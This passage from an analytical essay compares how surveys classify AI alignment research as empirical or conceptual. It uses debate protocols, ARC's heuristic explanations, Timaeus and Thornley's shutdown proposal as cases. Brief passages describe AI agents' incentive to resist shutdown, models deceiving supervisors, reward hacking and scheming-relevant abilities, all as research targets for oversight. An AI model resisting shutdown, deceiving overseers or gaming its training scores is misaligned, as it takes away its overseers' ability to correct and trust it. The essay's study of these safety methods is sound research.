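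Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded with a new protocol:

1. One AI system, the prover, breaks the main claim into subclaims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability looks wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

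If the prover's argument contains a mistake that neither side can find, the prover can't reliably tell which probability is wrong, so the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only with a "stable" argument, one that still holds when the probabilities of its subclaims shift slightly.

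These conclusions rest on proofs, so the paper is formal theory. An earlier version had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and fixed by changing the definition of stability. But the problem it addresses came out of experiments, and its main assumption may need more experiments. The research agenda for UK AISI's alignment team lists seven empirical and seven theoretical problems that arise from debate, with stability in both groups. Theorists would look for ways to turn unstable arguments into stable ones, while experimenters would find out whether instability is a problem in practice.

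Other researchers test debate on people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. They recruited 507 people as judges across five experiments. When people judged alone, reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI adviser that argued for one answer didn't help (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%.

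Arb Research labels the whole debate agenda as both engineering and cognitive. Its listed outputs include the prover-estimator protocol, the COVID-19 experiment, and a third kind of paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). This paper sets out an argument for how debate could help make an AI system safe and the assumptions that argument requires. Arb Research lists it under debate, under an agenda on using existing models to align later ones, and under "asymptotic guarantees" in the Theory section. Benjamin Hilton of UK AISI, a co-author, is named under both debate and asymptotic guarantees.

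In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese counts all 50 of UK AISI's technical FTEs under evals. Arb Research estimates that 5 to 10 FTEs work on asymptotic guarantees, an agenda that UK AISI funds and, judging by the names, mostly staffs. Moving these people to the conceptual side would raise McAleese's clearly conceptual total from 12 FTEs (2.0%) to between 17 and 22 (up to 3.6%). That would overcorrect if some of them run experiments, which seems likely given UK AISI's plans.

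### Mathematics about trained networks

Arb Research calls ARC's agenda "heuristic explanations." The aim is to work out mathematically how a network will behave, at least as accurately as by running it on a sample of inputs. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one input in a billion. A million test runs would almost certainly miss it, but an estimate derived from the network's internal structure might not.

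McAleese puts ARC under theoretical research, while Arb Research labels ARC's agenda both cognitive and maths/philosophy. Both classifications make sense, since ARC studies the computations inside a network, as interpretability researchers do, but mainly uses mathematics to do it.

Some of the agenda's conclusions could rest on proof and others on experiment. A proof that an estimation method beats sampling would be conceptual, while a demonstration that it beat sampling on ten networks would be empirical. Parts of the agenda also appear elsewhere in the inventory. One intended use is "mechanistic anomaly detection", which means noticing when a model reaches its answer in an unusual way. Arb Research files a paper about doing this in language models under the agenda on using existing models to align later ones.

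Timaeus also starts from mathematics, in this case singular learning theory, but many of its results are measurements. The theory concerns how a learning system settles on one solution among many that fit the data. Its learning coefficient roughly measures how complex the solution is, and researchers can estimate it at successive points in a training run. A sharp change suggests that the network has started to solve its task in a different way.

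McAleese and Arb Research both count this work as interpretability, which is reasonable because a claim that a particular network changed at a particular point rests on measurement. But UK AISI includes singular learning theory in its list of theoretical problems. It suggests using "susceptibilities", a tool from the theory, to find what change in the training data would produce a given change in behaviour. Arb Research's reverse engineering category, which is part of interpretability, includes a paper that uses the same tool to interpret small language models.

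### Thornley's shutdown proposal

An AI agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Thornley, a philosopher, proposes giving agents preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. An agent that doesn't prefer a long run to a short one has no reason to give anything up for a longer one. He supports the proposal with philosophical argument and theorems. He and his colleagues have also trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to see whether rewards can produce such preferences.

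Arb Research lists Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* under "behavior alignment theory", with the label maths/philosophy. But the paper describes its agenda as a path from theory to practice. Researchers form hypotheses about powerful agents, try to prove when those hypotheses hold, test them where feasible, and then design training environments. If the plan works, much of the later effort will go into experiments and engineering, and the maths/philosophy label will be out of date.

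The table shows where each case ends up.

| Case | McAleese | Arb Research | UK AISI's agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Evals, for everyone at UK AISI | Engineering and cognitive, with some of the same people under Theory | Both empirical and theoretical problems |
| ARC's heuristic explanations | Theoretical | Cognitive and maths/philosophy, under Theory | Theoretical problems |
| Timaeus | Interpretability | Cognitive, under interpretability | Singular learning theory is among the theoretical problems |
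| Thornley's proposal | No entry | Maths/philosophy, under Theory | No entry |

### Why the labels disagree

McAleese's categories mostly describe topics, and a topic rarely determines whether the work is empirical or conceptual. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, outlines a research area that needs "both theoretical advances and empirical testing". A database that recorded only the area's name couldn't show whether a grant paid for proofs or experiments.

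Labelling a project by its output can also hide conceptual work. A benchmark looks empirical because people use it to test models, but UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* describes benchmarks as a way to turn "abstract conceptual challenges into measurable tasks". Before anyone can measure whether a model deceives its supervisors, somebody has to decide what counts as deception and which behaviour would reveal it, which may take longer than running the test.

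Whether a paper counts as empirical or conceptual here depends on what its main conclusions rest on. This test gives sensible results for the two debate papers, by Brown-Cohen and by Carro, but only someone who reads them can apply it. It doesn't classify an agenda that contains both papers.

Even a careful label can leave out the arguments that shaped an experiment. Carro and colleagues tested panels of judges partly because Voudouris and colleagues had argued, on theoretical grounds, that juries could make it harder for a debater to exploit judges' mistakes. In the experiments, weighted voting among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any panel method. A count of papers would record this study as one empirical paper and might also include the theoretical paper, but it wouldn't show that the theory helped motivate the experiment.

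Carro and colleagues also did a lot of reasoning that never became a separate paper. They wanted to know whether debate corrects people's existing beliefs, so they built pairs of general and specific claims. For instance, someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is more likely to accept a false claim about American policy towards them in the 1970s. They also required each debater to stick to one general position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up agreeing. The experiment couldn't have answered the question without these choices, but none of the usual rules would classify it as conceptual work because of them.

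Projects also change over time. Debate began as a proposal with proofs, and experiments later played a larger part. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, researchers first found that short debates didn't help judges who lacked full access to the relevant text. Later studies found a benefit when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. In 2026 Kenton and colleagues reported the first evidence that training models through debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. Someone who worked on debate throughout could have moved from theory to experiments without changing topic.

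Some people do both kinds of work. Irving helped write the prover-estimator proofs and also played an important early role in establishing reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to Resolution, formerly called Sequent. According to *Resolution*, a company profile on the jobs site Built In Charlotte, researchers from Timaeus and UK AISI's alignment team founded the organisation in May 2026 with $160 million in initial funding. So researchers from two of the four cases now work in one organisation, which plans both theory and experiments.

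Resolution is a problem for a headcount that gives each organisation one label, and a bigger problem for a grant count. Its initial funding is about 21 times the total for the 20 grants sorted earlier from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, so whichever label it received would dominate a small sample. Resolution describes its focus as theory and names ARC and Simplex as other growing theory organisations, but McAleese labels Simplex as interpretability.

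### Disputes about the categories themselves

Alex Altair, who leads the agent foundations group Dovetail, titled a 2025 post *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*. If that is right, a count with only the categories "mathematics" and "experiment" has no good place for his field. Arb Research describes agent foundations as developing both "philosophical clarity" and mathematical formalisations of ideas such as agency and abstraction, but proofs can't settle the philosophical part.

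This is a good reason to distinguish conceptual work from formal theory. It is a weaker objection to separating conceptual from empirical work, because agent foundations can be conceptual without being mathematics or science in the usual sense.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, question the other term in the count, "alignment". (Svarc works at Arb Research.) They distinguish three aims that researchers pursue under that name:

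- making AI systems do reliably what their developers want
- keeping deployed systems from creating or worsening harmful social trends
- preventing powerful systems from pursuing goals that lead to a takeover

Jha and colleagues argue that these aims can conflict. Reducing a model's tendency to make things up serves the first aim and can serve the second by limiting misinformation. But it also makes the model more competent, which someone worried about takeover may not want without extra safeguards. An experiment that reduces made-up answers could therefore count as alignment research under one definition and be counterproductive under another.

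Their distinction affects the estimated split between empirical and conceptual work, although they don't discuss that split. Work aimed at superhuman systems is more often conceptual, so counting only researchers concerned with takeover would probably give a higher conceptual share than counting everyone who tries to make chatbots more reliable.

Jha and colleagues also consider the objection that they should have supported their claims with data, such as surveys or citation counts. They reply that researchers have to clarify the concepts before they can measure them. For instance, Roytburg and Miller's finding that safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately can't show whether their aims conflict. This is a fair point about that data, but researchers can start counting before everyone agrees on a definition. If they state the definition they use, the count can still be useful to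 people who prefer another.

Their paper may also lead to experiments, because they suggest measuring how often methods that reduce made-up answers also improve abilities a model could use for scheming. If somebody runs that study, anyone counting papers will classify it as empirical, even though the question came from a conceptual argument.

### The case for a rough split

The two labels are still useful despite the hard cases. A proof about an idealised agent is conceptual and a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice is empirical, and none of the objections above would reverse those labels. Classifying papers individually also removes most of the difficulty with debate, because the prover-estimator paper is clearly conceptual and the study with 507 judges is clearly empirical.

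UK AISI also finds the division useful. It plans theory and experiments as one programme because each depends on the other, but it keeps separate lists of problems. This makes sense when it is looking for both complexity theorists and people who can run studies with human participants. A funder or employer may need to know which skills are scarce, even if the projects are mixed.

The larger the mixed group, the less a rough split can show. Suppose 75 of 100 papers are clearly empirical, 10 are clearly conceptual and 15 are mixed. The empirical share is then between 75% and 90%, so most of the work is empirical however someone classifies the mixed papers. The conceptual share could be anywhere from 10% to 25%, which is too wide a range to show whether conceptual work has doubled.

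### Three ways to record mixed work

A primary label and fractional counting both produce a single conceptual share. A third option is to give each project two scores, one for argument and one for experiment. In the table below, 0 means the main conclusions don't depend on that kind of support, 1 means it strengthens them, and 2 means they need it. Each entry is a rough judgement of the case as a whole, and the percentages are only illustrative because nobody has published how these researchers divide their time.

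| Case | Primary label | Conceptual part under fractional counting | Argument score | Experiment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | No clear answer | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| ARC's heuristic explanations | Conceptual | 90% | 2 | 1 |
| Timaeus | Empirical | 30% | 2 | 2 |
| Thornley's proposal | Conceptual | 80% | 2 | 1 |

If the four cases count equally, the primary labels give a conceptual share of 50% or 75%, depending on which label debate gets. Fractional counting gives 62.5% and is less sensitive to small mistakes. If the conceptual part of Timaeus's work were 55% instead of 30%, the fractional share would rise by about 6 percentage points. Under primary labels, the same correction would make Timaeus conceptual and raise the share by 25 points.

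Fractional counting tells us less about papers than about how people spend their time. A paper with a weak argument and a weak experiment could count as 50% conceptual, the same as debate, where both are essential. Separate conceptual and empirical scores would distinguish them, with the weak paper scoring 1 on each and debate scoring 2 on each.

The scores also show that Timaeus depends on theory, which its primary label doesn't reflect. Without singular learning theory, nobody would know what a change in the learning coefficient meant. But the scores don't divide the four cases into shares that add up to 100%, because two cases need both argument and experiment. Argument is essential in all four (100%) and experiment in two (50%).

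Giving each paper two scores also takes more work, because readers have to make two judgements and a census would have to check their agreement on each. The argument score is probably harder to apply consistently, because every experiment needs some interpretation. If readers treated all interpretation as essential argument, almost every paper would get a 2 for argument.

The study by Carro and colleagues shows why readers might disagree on scores. Its narrower conclusion, that debate improved these judges' accuracy on these questions, rests mainly on the data. Its broader conclusion is that the results support debate as a way for people to oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. That requires an argument that non-experts judging Claude Opus 4.5 are in a similar enough position to people judging a superhuman system. A reader might give argument a 1 when scoring the narrower conclusion,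 but would have good reason to give it a 2 when scoring the broader one.
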